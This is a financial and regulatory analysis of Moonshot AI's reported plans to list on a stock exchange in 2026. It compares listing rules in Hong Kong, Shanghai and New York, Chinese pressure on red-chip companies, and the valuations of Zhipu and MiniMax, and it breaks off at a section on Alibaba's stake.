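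After Moonshot released K2.5 in January, its monthly sales exceeded its revenue for the whole of 2025, according to one of Bloomberg's sources in March. GMT8Press said sales passed the 2025 total in only 20 days. It also cited figures from the payments company Stripe showing that individual subscribers rose 8,280% in January and another 123.8% in February. Moonshot would then have had almost 190 times as many subscribers as in December, which is possible only from a very small base. Its annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription and usage income scaled up to a year, passed $100 million in early March, according to LatePost.

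An ARR of $100 million is about $8.3 million a month. If the claim about monthly sales refers to the same income, Moonshot made less than $10 million in all of 2025. But the two may differ, because "sales" can include annual subscriptions paid upfront. The $18 billion valuation was about 180 times ARR, so investors were paying mostly for future growth.

Faster growth made Moonshot's shares easier to sell to the public, but it wasn't a reason to hurry, because the last full year in a prospectus filed in 2026 would be 2025, before most of the growth. A company in that position would benefit from talking to banks early and listing once its accounts showed the growth.

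The talks could have been meant to impress private investors. An IPO would give those investors a way to sell their shares, and having a credible alternative source of money would help Moonshot hold out for a better price. The dates offer little support for this explanation, because Bloomberg reported that Moonshot was seeking the $18 billion price on 14 March, 12 days before it reported the bank talks. They don't rule it out, though, since investors could have learned of the talks privately.

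Moonshot also had little need for such a tactic. Bloomberg reported in February that the company had opened additional financing in late January to meet demand, and 36Kr described a scramble in which venture funds' own backers were pressing them to take part. Many of these investors were already betting on a listing, despite Yang's letter. Moonshot did benefit from investors hoping for a listing, however, and talking to two banks was an easy way to encourage that hope.

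Staff pay may also have mattered. LatePost reported in May that competitors were trying to poach Moonshot's core employees and that the company planned to grant many more stock options that year. Options are worth more to an engineer who can eventually sell the shares, and engineers at Zhipu and MiniMax now had shares with a public price. No direct evidence shows that this influenced the March talks.

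### Could Yang have meant what he wrote?

Yang's letter is compatible with the talks. He had written about the "short term", and even if Moonshot had appointed a sponsor on 26 March, it would probably not have begun trading until late October, almost ten months after the letter. A founder in no rush to list can still ask bankers what a listing would involve, especially just after two competitors have listed.

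It is also unclear whether the talks began after the letter. Bloomberg reported them on 26 March but did not say when they started. If bankers had been visiting Moonshot since the autumn, when there was already market talk of a 2026 IPO, then the company changed its mind much less than the timing of the two news reports suggests.

Yang was also writing to employees who were about to watch two rivals go public, and he had reason to reassure them that Moonshot was staying private because it could afford to. The statement may still be true, but it is weak evidence of what he was discussing with banks or shareholders.

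His emphasis probably shifted. In December, he presented private funding as the better choice, and by March the company was exploring a listing as well. But it was still trying to raise money privately, even though that could delay a listing. A company in a hurry to list would more likely have stopped raising money and hired a sponsor.

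## The listing rules in Hong Kong, mainland China and the United States

Moonshot was large enough to list in Hong Kong, Shanghai or New York in March 2026, when its talks with the banks became public. But its Cayman holding company made a Shanghai listing difficult, and that month Chinese regulators were also discouraging companies with offshore parents from listing in Hong Kong.

### Hong Kong's route for young technology companies

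An ordinary applicant to the Hong Kong exchange must pass a test based on profit, or on market value combined with revenue and sometimes cash flow. AI developers often fail it because they spend heavily for years before they earn much. The exchange therefore added Chapter 18C to its rules in March 2023, for "specialist technology companies" in five industries. HKEX's *Listing of Specialist Technology Companies* includes AI in one of these, next-generation information technology.

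The minimum market value under the chapter depends on a company's revenue. According to JD Supra's *Hong Kong Stock Exchange Welcomes Specialist Tech Companies Under New Chapter 18C*, a "commercial" company earned at least HK$250 million (about $32 million) from its specialist technology in its last audited year, and a "pre-commercial" company earned less. HKEX originally required a market value of at least HK$6 billion from commercial companies and HK$10 billion from pre-commercial ones. Few companies applied, and the regulators temporarily lowered both figures, to HK$4 billion for commercial companies, according to JD Supra.

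At a valuation of $18 billion, or about HK$140 billion, Moonshot would have easily met all of these minimums. If its 2025 revenue was under $10 million, as its reported monthly sales and ARR suggest, it would have counted as pre-commercial in any application based on that year's accounts.

In March 2026, Chapter 18C also required an applicant to have meaningful investment from sophisticated independent investors, who then had to accept a lock-up. Moonshot had several large backers whose earlier investments might have counted, although the exchange would have had to decide which of them were independent.

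Since May 2025, the Hong Kong exchange's Technology Enterprises Channel has helped technology companies understand the listing rules and prepare before they apply, according to HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026). Moonshot could have used it without the public finding out, but no report indicates that it did.

### Founders' votes and confidential filing

HKEX published that review on 13 March 2026, 13 days before Bloomberg's Moonshot story. The exchange proposed relaxing several rules, including those on weighted voting rights, which let a founder hold shares that carry more votes each than ordinary shares.

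The exchange had lost a lot of business by not allowing such shares. Between 2008 and 2017, 81 Chinese companies in newer industries listed in the United States although they were big enough for Hong Kong's main board. The 39 with weighted voting raised $35.9 billion of the group's $38.8 billion. Hong Kong began to allow weighted voting in 2018, with limits that the March proposals would loosen.

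| Rule on weighted voting | In March 2026 | As proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Company's market value | HK$40 billion, or HK$10 billion with revenue of HK$1 billion | HK$20 billion, or HK$6 billion with revenue of HK$600 million |
| Most votes per special share | 10 | 20, if the company is worth at least HK$40 billion |
| Smallest stake for the holders of special shares | 10%, with occasional exceptions | 5%, if worth at least HK$4 billion |

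The lower market values made no difference to a company of Moonshot's size, but the other two changes could have. Under the old limits, a founder with 10% of the shares and ten votes on each would have 100 votes for every 90 held by others, or 52.6% of the total. Under the new limits, a founder with only 5% could have 20 votes on each share, giving 100 votes against 95, or 51.3%. At a valuation of $18 billion, that 5% would be worth about HK$7 billion, well above the minimum. These changes would help any founder whose stake shrinks with each funding round. The March coverage does not indicate whether Yang wanted special shares.

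The proposal on confidential filing meant that a specialist technology company would no longer lose its automatic right to confidentiality by earning more. Under the old rules, such a company could keep its application private only if it listed under Chapter 18C, and it had to use the ordinary route once it could pass one of the ordinary tests. Moonshot's sales were growing so fast that it might have lost the right if it had waited for another year's accounts. American exchanges already let companies file confidentially, as KPMG noted. Confidential filing keeps an AI developer's competitors from reading about its plans and technology months before it lists.

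The exchange adopted the proposals with minor changes on 24 July, effective immediately, according to HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026). In March, Moonshot and its bankers could not know whether the changes would be in place in time for the IPO.

While the exchange was making it easier for companies to qualify, Hong Kong regulators were putting more pressure on sponsors, the banks that prepare applications. GMT Eight's *Hong Kong's fundraising boom is running into a new reality* (2026) described closer scrutiny of sponsors, applications and the conduct of share sales. The exchange could already return an application that was not substantially complete and display the sponsor's name on its website. Under the March proposals, it would also name the other professional firms responsible, such as the lawyers and accountants.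 The eight-week wait before reapplying would start later, after any review of the decision. In July, the exchange added that it would publish its reasons for returning an application.

Moonshot would have to rewrite much of its prospectus if it replaced its holding company partway through an application. CICC or Goldman Sachs, whose reputation as a sponsor would be at stake, might well have wanted the structure settled before Moonshot applied. This is an inference from the listing rules, since neither bank has discussed the matter.

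### Shanghai and the offshore parent

Moonshot's losses would not have barred it from listing in Shanghai. The STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, has several listing standards. The one for companies with little or no revenue requires an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan (about $560 million), a product with a large potential market and evidence of progress in developing it. The CSRC opened this standard to AI companies in June 2025. A month later, the exchange launched a "growth tier" of 32 unprofitable technology companies, with its own delisting rules and stronger risk warnings, as Regulation Asia's *China Securities Regulatory Commission* reported.

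AI companies were using the board too. SHIO's *15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an article on a Shanghai government website, reports that the AI chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX had listed in the city. It adds that domestic investors treat home-grown computing power as a strategic asset. It is hard to know whether they would have valued a chatbot company as generously, because chips are much closer to the centre of China's industrial policy.

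The offshore parent was a bigger obstacle. Mainland exchanges mostly list mainland companies. A red chip can apply to sell either shares there or Chinese depositary receipts, which trade on the mainland and represent shares in a foreign company. For a red chip not yet listed elsewhere, the STAR Market requires an expected market value of 10 billion yuan, or 5 billion with revenue of 500 million. Moonshot's valuation was many times the higher figure. But few red chips have taken this route, according to the academic article *Introducing Chinese depositary receipts to accommodate red-chips*, which recommends that policymakers relax the entry rules.

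The difficulty for red chips in general is documented, but its influence on Moonshot is an inference. It can't be the only reason Chinese AI developers prefer Hong Kong, because Zhipu, a mainland company with no offshore parent to remove, also listed there. Hong Kong's foreign investors probably mattered to both Moonshot and Zhipu.

Dismantling the Cayman company would also remove the obstacle to listing in Shanghai. With a mainland parent, Moonshot could apply to either exchange, or to both in turn. In August 2026, the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised to support Hong Kong-listed companies that wanted to sell shares and bonds on the mainland, according to Caixin's *China Backs Hong Kong Firms for Mainland Listings* (2026).

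### New York

The best-documented obstacles to a New York listing came from Chinese regulation. Since 31 March 2023, a company must file with the CSRC before it lists in the United States or Hong Kong and get approval from any other regulator concerned, as Kitco's *China's new rules for offshore listings spark concern about lengthy approval process* (2023) explained. The filing requirement is the same for both places, but a lawyer said that the gate to the United States was "basically locked up for now". The CSRC cleared 55 US listings in 2024 and 12 in 2025, according to Han Kun's figures in ION Analytics, while its approvals for Hong Kong nearly doubled.

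All 67 of those US listings used an offshore company. The CSRC cleared no mainland company to list directly in the United States in either year. A red chip that unwinds its structure would therefore have many precedents for listing in Hong Kong but no recent precedent in New York. Advisers told ION Analytics that the pressure on red chips probably applied to both destinations. If so, it was a much greater obstacle to listing in the United States than in Hong Kong.

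China's data rules also favour Hong Kong. In July 2021, after an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi, China's internet regulator announced that companies with data on more than a million users would need a security review before listing on a foreign exchange, fDi Intelligence reported. A draft regulation later that year required a review for Hong Kong listings only on national security grounds, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech giants to face cybersecurity reviews for IPOs in Hong Kong*. An official told callers that the foreign-listing rules shouldn't cover the city because it "isn't a foreign country", The Edge Singapore reported. Kimi almost certainly had more than a million users, so Moonshot would have needed a security review, with an uncertain outcome, before listing in New York.

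American investment restrictions are less useful for explaining the choice of exchange, because they apply to American investors wherever the company lists. US Treasury rules in force since January 2025 ban some American investments in Chinese AI developers and require investors to report others, depending partly on how much computing power a company used to train its models. The rules generally exempt shares that already trade on an exchange, so American funds might have found Moonshot easier to invest in after a listing in either city. No reporting connects these rules to Moonshot's plans.

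The American exchanges themselves were open to Chinese companies. HKEX counted 377 companies from Greater China that traded in the United States but not in Hong Kong at the end of 2025. In September 2025, Nasdaq proposed requiring companies that operate mainly in China to raise at least $25 million in an IPO, which would exclude only small companies. A 2020 US law can force a Chinese company off American exchanges if US inspectors cannot examine its auditor's work. Inspectors have had access since 2022, so the law was not a barrier in March 2026, but a company planning a New York listing would have had to consider how long that access would last.

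### Beijing's pressure on red chips

On 17 March, nine days before its Moonshot story, Bloomberg reported that regulators had been discouraging red chips from applying to list in Hong Kong. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026), the CSRC had already asked some companies to overhaul their structures first, though regulators had not banned such listings.

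The CSRC soon confirmed the main point of the anonymous accounts, that some red chips had recently received guidance to unwind, according to a Reuters story of 18 March, Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026). The CSRC played down the scale, referring to a "small number" of companies and "normal regulatory requirements", and said it had consistently supported lawful listings in Hong Kong and elsewhere, as Macau Daily Times' *Beijing tightens the IPO gate to Hong Kong* (2026) reported.

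Lawyers and bankers described a broader instruction. One lawyer told ION Analytics that it covered applications already under review as well as new ones, and that listing through a mainland company would become the norm, with few exceptions. The South China Morning Post saw a memo showing that regulators had urged some red chips to issue H shares instead.

The pressure also seems to have started well before Bloomberg reported it, since a banker dated the first such requests to 2025. In June 2026, the CSRC cleared Momenta, a self-driving technology company with a Cayman parent. It was the regulator's first approval of a red chip in more than four months, according to *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown* (Qi, 2026). The previous approval therefore came no later than mid-February, so when Moonshot's talks became public, the CSRC had not approved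 a red chip like Moonshot for at least five weeks.

Mainland companies were still listing freely in Hong Kong. Zawya's *Five Chinese firms seek $680mln in Hong Kong listings amid red-chip scrutiny* (2026) reported that five launched share sales there on 20 March, including the AI company Extreme Vision, which develops computer vision. The CSRC objected to the legal structure but still accepted Hong Kong as a place to list.

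The legal basis for the pressure was the filing system that began in March 2023. Before then, a company with an offshore parent could list abroad without the CSRC's approval. The new system gave the CSRC a chance to object, which it was using by March 2026. That month, it told Reuters that it was reviewing the "necessity and compliance" of offshore structures, focusing mostly on those set up since the new system began.

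That cut-off was awkward for Moonshot, which raised its first outside money around June 2023. None of the reports gives the Cayman company's founding date, but it was probably set up after the cut-off or shortly before it. MiniMax, which listed as a Cayman company in January, and Momenta were both older, so their success was a poor guide to Moonshot's chances.

In November, the CSRC made the distinction a firm condition. It told law firms that red chips established after the 2023 rules must move their legal home to mainland China before listing elsewhere, according to unnamed people cited in a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026). In March, nobody outside the regulator could be sure of this, and the word "necessity" still suggested that a company with a good enough reason might keep its offshore parent.

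### How many companies it affected

Red chips were already a minority of Hong Kong listings. Offshore holding companies accounted for about a fifth of the 131 Hong Kong listings that China approved in 2025, and most of those companies used a red-chip structure, according to Han Kun. Of the 186 companies that applied to the Hong Kong exchange between the start of 2026 and 18 March, about 27 were red chips and 154 planned to issue H shares, according to GMT Eight (2026).

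AsiaOne's story makes the later drop in approvals look steeper than it was. It compares six red-chip approvals for Hong Kong in 2026, up to late November, with 50 in 2025. But 50 is too many for Hong Kong alone if offshore companies made up only a fifth of 131. According to Han Kun's table in ION Analytics, the CSRC cleared 29 listings by offshore companies in Hong Kong in 2025, plus 12 in the United States, seven in Taiwan and two in Singapore, for a total of 50. That 50, a Reuters figure, therefore probably covers every destination. If so, Hong Kong approvals fell from 29 to six, still a drop of almost four-fifths.

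### What regulators wanted

The CSRC's only public explanation was that some red chips had "relatively low ownership transparency and higher compliance risks". The complaint has some substance, because a Cayman company's shareholder register is closed to the public and there may be several more companies between it and the business. A sponsor can ask the company who its owners are, but a regulator in Beijing may have trouble checking the answer.

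Three people told Reuters that the push came from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning body, which thought there was too little oversight of how red chips used the money they raised. A Cayman company that sells shares receives the money outside China, while the seller in an H-share listing is a mainland company that Chinese authorities supervise directly. A separate Chinese rule on the proceeds of offshore IPOs and later share sales was due to take effect on 1 April, according to The Bamboo Works. If Beijing could regulate the money without changing companies' structures, the use of proceeds was probably not its only concern.

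Capital flight is a related worry. Tian Meng, a lawyer at Dacheng Law Offices, told Reuters that people had always accused red chips of helping money leave the country and of dodging mainland rules. Shareholders can sell shares in a Cayman company to each other or to a foreign buyer without any mainland shares changing hands.

Manus, an AI startup that began in China and moved to Singapore, announced the completion of its sale to Meta on 29 December 2025. China's commerce ministry did not say it would review the deal until 8 January. On 25 March, the day before Bloomberg's Moonshot story, a media report said that China had barred Manus's two co-founders from travelling abroad. One of ION Analytics' lawyers saw the case as proof that Beijing struggles to regulate a company based overseas in real time. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot had its staff and business in Beijing, but as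 a Chinese AI company with a Cayman parent, it was likely to raise the same concern.

Some of ION Analytics' advisers also suggested that Beijing wanted to keep AI models and data under onshore ownership and to discourage American funds from investing in strategic industries. This is plausible, but the regulators haven't said it; it is the opinion of people who deal with them. It also can't explain the whole policy, because the red chips in the CSRC's queue on 20 March included a grocery chain, a hotpot chain and a cosmetics brand.

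### The cost of leaving the Cayman Islands

To unwind a red chip, a company has to move ownership of its business back to the mainland, and its offshore investors have to exchange or sell their shares. That can trigger taxes and require new approvals. Bankers told Reuters that the work would delay some IPOs by at least six months, and that some companies might give up because of the expense.

The delay continues after the listing. Kenny How of the Hong Kong Securities & Futures Professionals Association pointed out that investors in an unwound company face a 12-month lock-up. Chinese company law generally bars holders of existing shares from selling for a year after a listing, whereas major shareholders of a Cayman company typically agree to wait 180 days. Six months of restructuring and six extra months of lock-up would delay a foreign fund's first chance to sell by about a year. Shares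 in the company's rivals had multiplied in value within three months, so a year's delay could greatly raise or lower the fund's return.

Currency controls add to the difficulty, since a fund that sells shares in a mainland company may have to satisfy China's foreign-exchange rules before it can move the proceeds abroad. A reform known as "full circulation" has made H shares more practical by letting a mainland company convert its unlisted shares into shares that trade in Hong Kong. Without that conversion, early investors could be left with shares they could not sell on the exchange.

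Some funds may not want mainland shares. Dollar funds typically invest through offshore companies, and some would face extra regulatory procedures if they invested directly in a company incorporated in China, said Michael Yu, who runs the Hong Kong office of the law firm Cooley, in the firm's *Stricter Chinese Scrutiny of Offshore Vehicles a Blow for Tech and Biotech* (2026). This mattered to Moonshot even before an IPO because it was still raising private money.

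The founder has less to lose from a mainland parent company than some accounts suggest, because it would not automatically mean one share, one vote. Macau Daily Times listed weighted voting among the benefits of an offshore structure, but KPMG expected Hong Kong's looser voting rules to appeal to companies listed both on the mainland and in Hong Kong.

Reactions to the policy depended largely on whether people had existing shareholders or future buyers in mind. Zhou Zhimin, a biotech asset manager, told Reuters that a sudden and poorly explained tightening could damage dollar investors' confidence. Others warned that it threatened the exit route that Hong Kong's boom had just reopened for private equity and venture capital. Kenny Ng, a strategist at China Everbright Securities International, thought the main aim was to improve the quality of listed companies, which would help the market and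 protect investors in the long run.

Ng's argument is strongest on ownership. Investors benefit from knowing who controls a company, and a mainland parent may make that easier to establish. But moving the parent to the mainland doesn't improve the company's products or accounts, and a red chip listing in Hong Kong already needs a sponsor and a full prospectus, like any other applicant. Pressure on sponsors seems more likely to improve quality than pressure on red chips.

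Zhou's complaint about the lack of explanation is well founded. After the March warning, some red chips kept applying without changing their structures, hoping to persuade the CSRC that they needed them. Most failed, according to one of Reuters' sources, and those failures led to the stricter policy in November. A clear rule in March would have saved these companies up to eight months.

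## Share prices and fundraising figures in Hong Kong

Zhipu and MiniMax began trading in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026 respectively, each worth roughly $6.5 billion at its offer price. On 26 March, the day of the Bloomberg story about Moonshot, China Daily reported that each was worth about $40 billion, a rise that bankers could cite in favour of a Hong Kong listing for Moonshot.

### Two listings in two days

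| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| What the public could buy | H shares of a mainland company | Class A shares of a Cayman company |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Money raised, before extra shares | HK$4.35 billion | HK$4.19 billion |
| Money raised, by KPMG's later count | HK$5.0 billion | HK$5.5 billion |
| Value at the offer price | $6.6 billion | About $6.5 billion (estimated from the proportion sold) |
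| Value on 19 January | $13 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Value on 26 March | About $40 billion | About $40 billion |

Reported amounts raised differ because a company can sell extra shares when demand is strong. The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026) gave HK$4.35 billion for Zhipu on its first day, while KPMG's *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets* (2026) listed HK$5.0 billion at the end of March. Adding 15% to Zhipu's offer once, and to MiniMax's twice, produces KPMG's figures almost exactly, so both companies probably used 15% options to sell extra shares.

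Some of the demand figures overstate investors' interest. The Hong Kong public's part of Zhipu's offer was oversubscribed 1,159 times, according to Zhou, in *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*. MiniMax's offer drew HK$253.3 billion of margin orders, which applicants place with money borrowed from brokers, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times*. But the public's part of that offer was initially worth only about HK$210 million, and people who expect to receive a small fraction of the shares they request tend to request more. Orders from large funds are better evidence of demand, and they covered the international part of Zhipu's offer about 15 times. MiniMax chose the top of its price range and planned to stop taking institutional orders a day early, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026).

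Zhipu had an ordinary first day. *Zhipu AI Shares Fall Below IPO Price in Hong Kong Debut* (TMTPost, 2026) reported that the shares opened at HK$120 and slipped to HK$116.10, just under the offer price. They closed at HK$131.50, up about 13%, according to China Daily (2026). The Edge Singapore noted that, at its offer price, Zhipu was worth less than the chip designers Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX. Most of the enthusiasm for language-model companies came later. Zhipu and MiniMax had both roughly doubled in value by 19 January, and from there they tripled or nearly tripled by late March.

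The two companies took different legal routes to the exchange. HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* announced dealings in H shares of Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company. For MiniMax, HKEX announced dealings in Class A ordinary shares. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had 72.1% of the votes at the listing, according to WireScreen, though his companies held less than a quarter of the shares after MiniMax sold new shares in July.

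Moonshot resembled MiniMax more closely than Zhipu, since both Moonshot and MiniMax had a Cayman parent and a founder in firm control. But in March, Chinese regulators were making it harder to list through an offshore parent, as MiniMax had. Moonshot might need to adopt Zhipu's legal form to have a chance at a share price like MiniMax's. StepFun, another Chinese developer, dismantled its offshore structure in April and was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong.

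### The wider boom

Hong Kong was the world's busiest exchange for IPOs in 2025. Companies raised $36.9 billion there, compared with $27.6 billion on Nasdaq. In local currency, the Hong Kong total was HK$286.9 billion, up 226% from HK$88.0 billion in 2024.

Hong Kong's IPO boom continued into 2026. In the first quarter, 40 companies raised HK$109.9 billion ($14.2 billion), a third of the money raised in IPOs worldwide. KPMG calculated that this was 489% more than in the same quarter of 2025, which had been quiet. It was 53% more than in an average quarter of 2025.

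Hong Kong's lead over the mainland exchanges was especially large. The mainland exchanges raised a combined 27.4 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the quarter. The biggest mainland IPO raised 2.9 billion yuan (about $420 million), less than either Zhipu or MiniMax had raised. A company seeking a large sum could reasonably conclude that it would be easier to raise in Hong Kong.

Most of the money raised in Hong Kong, though, went to companies unlike Moonshot. The quarter's two largest IPOs were by Muyuan, a pig farmer, and Eastroc, a maker of energy drinks. Companies with shares on both the mainland and Hong Kong exchanges raised 61% of the total, while Zhipu and MiniMax together raised less than a tenth. The totals show that investors were buying many kinds of new shares, but Moonshot and its bankers had only Zhipu and MiniMax as examples for pricing a Chinese language-model company.

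### Was Moonshot cheap?

Moonshot was valued at $18 billion in its March funding talks, 45% as much as either rival. An investor might have concluded that a listing would more than double its value. Whether that was reasonable depends on how much business each company had.

| | Value on 26 March | Revenue in 2025 | Value ÷ revenue | ARR in early 2026 | Value ÷ ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $40 billion | $79 million | About 510 | Over $150 million | About 270 |
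| Zhipu | $40 billion | $105 million | About 380 | $250 million, from its API only | About 160 |
| Moonshot | $18 billion | No audited figure | – | Over $100 million | About 180 |

The revenue figures come from the listed companies' annual results. MiniMax (2026) published its results on 2 March. Zhipu published at the end of the month, so on 26 March investors still had only forecasts of its revenue, which averaged 756 million yuan. China Daily (2026) reported that the actual figure was 724.3 million yuan.

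ARR can differ widely from audited revenue. Zhipu's cloud platform and API, through which customers pay to use its models, brought in 26.3% of its 2025 revenue, or about $28 million. By March, the API's ARR was $250 million, according to Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026), a summary of the company's earnings call. Dividing Moonshot's value by its ARR and its rivals' values by their 2025 revenue would therefore make Moonshot look far cheaper than it was.

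Most of Moonshot's apparent discount disappears when all three companies are compared on ARR. The MiniMax figure comes from KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million*. Moonshot would have been worth about $27 billion at MiniMax's multiple but only $16 billion at Zhipu's, less than private investors were reportedly considering. The $16 billion figure may still be too high, because Zhipu's ARR leaves out the software it installs for individual customers, which raises its multiple.

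The rivals' later accounts suggest that their ARR figures were realistic. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports first-half revenue of $116.6 million, well above half of its $150 million ARR. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports 953.9 million yuan, or about $138 million, which is also consistent with its ARR.

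Moonshot has no public accounts against which to check its figure, and reports of its income are hard to reconcile. TMTPost put Moonshot's 2024 revenue at about $29 million, but the company's reported monthly sales and ARR in early 2026 imply less than $10 million for all of 2025. Either revenue collapsed that year or the monthly "sales" included large advance payments, and a prospectus would show which.

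Moonshot's ARR was also rising quickly. It had reached $200 million by April, according to TNW, and an $18 billion valuation was then only 90 times ARR. Investors in the March talks may have taken into account revenue they expected within weeks.

### A price set by few shares

The rise in Zhipu's share price after its January listing benefited investors who bought at the offer price, but it did not increase the amount the company raised. Zhipu sold a stake of about 8.5% for $558 million. At the company's March value, the same stake would have brought in $3.4 billion.

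The March prices also came from trading in a small part of each company. MiniMax had offered about 8% of its shares, and 14 cornerstone investors, including Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, had agreed to buy HK$2.72 billion of the HK$4.19 billion offer. Cornerstone investors commit to a fixed amount before an offer opens and normally promise to hold the shares for about six months. If the earlier shareholders were locked up too, only about 3% of MiniMax was free to trade, or a little over 5% with the extra shares. At the company's $40 billion valuation, the larger stake would be worth perhaps $2 billion.

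When few shares are available and many people want to buy, the price can rise a long way. The owners could not all sell their shares for the full market value, however. If MiniMax's early investors had all tried to sell in March, the price would have fallen well before they finished. The same caution applies to Moonshot. Its listing would also give investors a third company to choose from, which would make Zhipu and MiniMax less scarce.

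The usual 180-day lock-up on MiniMax's major shareholders would have ended around 8 July. Zhipu's early investors faced the one-year lock-up that applies to mainland companies, so most of its older shares cannot be sold until January 2027.

Losses were another reason for caution. MiniMax's net loss for 2025 was about $1.87 billion, but Zhu explained in *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO* that most of it came from revaluing preferred shares as the company became more valuable. The adjusted loss of $250.9 million is a better guide to the business because the revaluation cost no cash, and it was still more than three times revenue. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan, while analysts had expected a loss of 3.76 billion. Its adjusted loss was 3.18 billion yuan. At that rate, the money from its IPO would have covered little more than a year of losses.

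In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's revenue almost quadrupled, but its adjusted loss of $293 million was larger than its loss for all of 2025. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, fell from 25% of revenue in 2025 to 18%. Zhipu's fell from 41% to 26%.

Companies that lose this much need to raise money repeatedly, and a high share price helps them do it. In July, MiniMax sold HK$16 billion of new shares and convertible debt (debt that the lender can exchange for shares), almost three times what it had raised in its IPO. Zhipu also sold more shares that month. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that had worked on Zhipu's IPO, called that sale the largest share financing by any company listed under Hong Kong's Chapter 18C. For Moonshot, the prospect of later sales like these was probably a better reason to list than the IPO price.

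### The queue

Any company attracted by these prices would have had many competitors. At the end of March, 366 companies had active public applications to list in Hong Kong, up from 86 at the end of 2024, and confidential applications would add to that total. In the first quarter, 233 companies applied and 40 listed. At that pace, listing all the applicants would take more than two years, although some always withdraw or let their applications lapse.

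Technology, media and telecommunications companies made up 35% of the queue, or nearly 130 applicants. Applications move at different speeds, so a well-known AI company might not wait strictly in turn, but it would still need the attention of the same regulators, lawyers and investors. KPMG mentioned pressure on professional resources and concern about the quality of documents.

The boom that made Hong Kong attractive had also caused congestion, which was still a concern in September. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) gives the congestion as one reason for Moonshot's reported interest in a second exchange.

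### What happened to the two shares

The rivals' market values soon diverged. By 6 May, MiniMax had fallen by about a fifth since late March, to HK$251.7 billion ($32 billion), while Zhipu had risen to around HK$414 billion ($53 billion), according to CnTechPost. By early June, MiniMax had recovered slightly to about HK$263.5 billion, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

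MiniMax's shares reached a record HK$1,330 in March, but began to fall quickly after the company released its M3 model on 1 June. On 25 November they closed at HK$87.40, 93% below the record and 47% below the offer price. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) reported these figures in an online article, *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*, and attributed the fall to the end of lock-ups, wider losses, stronger competition and a shortage of computing power.

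Zhipu fell too, but much less. Its shares dropped below HK$500 on 20 October, according to Eastmoney's *港股大模型股持续走低，智谱跌6%，MINIMAX跌7%* (2026). That was a little over half their price in early May but still more than four times the offer price. Both companies faced strong competition and needed scarce chips, so those problems alone do not explain the difference. The longer restriction on Zhipu's early investors may partly explain it, but it can't be the only reason, because the two prices had started to separate in the spring, before MiniMax's main lock-up was due to end.

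MiniMax released a new model, M4, on the evening of 3 December. The next day its shares rose by as much as 48%, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), but then fell back, losing much of the gain. Investors traded more than HK$14 billion of the shares that day, about a quarter of the company's value. China Fund News's *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊万, 2026) gave the price at midday on 7 December as HK$175.20. That price valued MiniMax at HK$61.8 billion (about $7.9 billion) and was 6% above the offer price of eleven months earlier.

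Moonshot could not have sold shares at the March prices that made a listing attractive, and those prices were a poor guide to the ones it would face when it listed. Its earliest likely first day of trading was about 22 October, two days after Zhipu's share price fell below HK$500.

### From prices to motives

The market figures show that Moonshot had a strong incentive to consider a listing, and they fit what Bloomberg's sources said about investors' fascination with AI. But the same prices did not lead every Chinese AI company to choose Hong Kong. Gordon noted that by July, DeepSeek was reportedly aiming to list in Shanghai. He suggested that companies regarded as national champions tended to list on the mainland first, while large internet companies still preferred Hong Kong.

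Investors' enthusiasm for AI is also hard to separate from their enthusiasm for Hong Kong. Zhipu and MiniMax traded only in Hong Kong, so they had no Shanghai share prices for comparison. Moore Threads and MetaX had soared on their first day of trading in Shanghai in December, which shows that mainland investors would also pay high prices for AI companies. By June, Zhipu and MiniMax were both preparing to list in Shanghai as well, despite their high share prices in Hong Kong.

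Moonshot's listing plan also continued despite a fall in MiniMax's shares, which had been declining for three months when the press reported in early September that Moonshot had filed for a Hong Kong IPO. Private investors were nevertheless valuing Moonshot at $50 billion, according to DealStreetAsia. If MiniMax's success had been Moonshot's main reason to list, the decline should have weakened the plan. However, Zhipu's shares were still worth several times their offer price, which could have encouraged Moonshot instead.

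## What filings show about Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaohongshu and 5Y Capital

Alibaba is the only one of these five investors that has published the size of its stake in Moonshot. It reported in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for about 36% of the company. Evidence on the other four comes mostly from press reports, although Tencent also appears on the share register of Moonshot's mainland company.

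| Investor | First reported investment | Known amounts | Known stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | February 2024 | About $0.8 billion by March 2024, plus part of later rounds | About 36% in 2024 |
| Tencent | Probably summer 2024 | Part of the $700 million or more raised in early 2026 | None |
| Meituan | October 2023 | $200 million in May 2026 | None |
| Xiaohongshu | February 2024 | None | None |
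| 5Y Capital | Early 2026 | Part of the same $700 million or more | None |

### Alibaba's 36%

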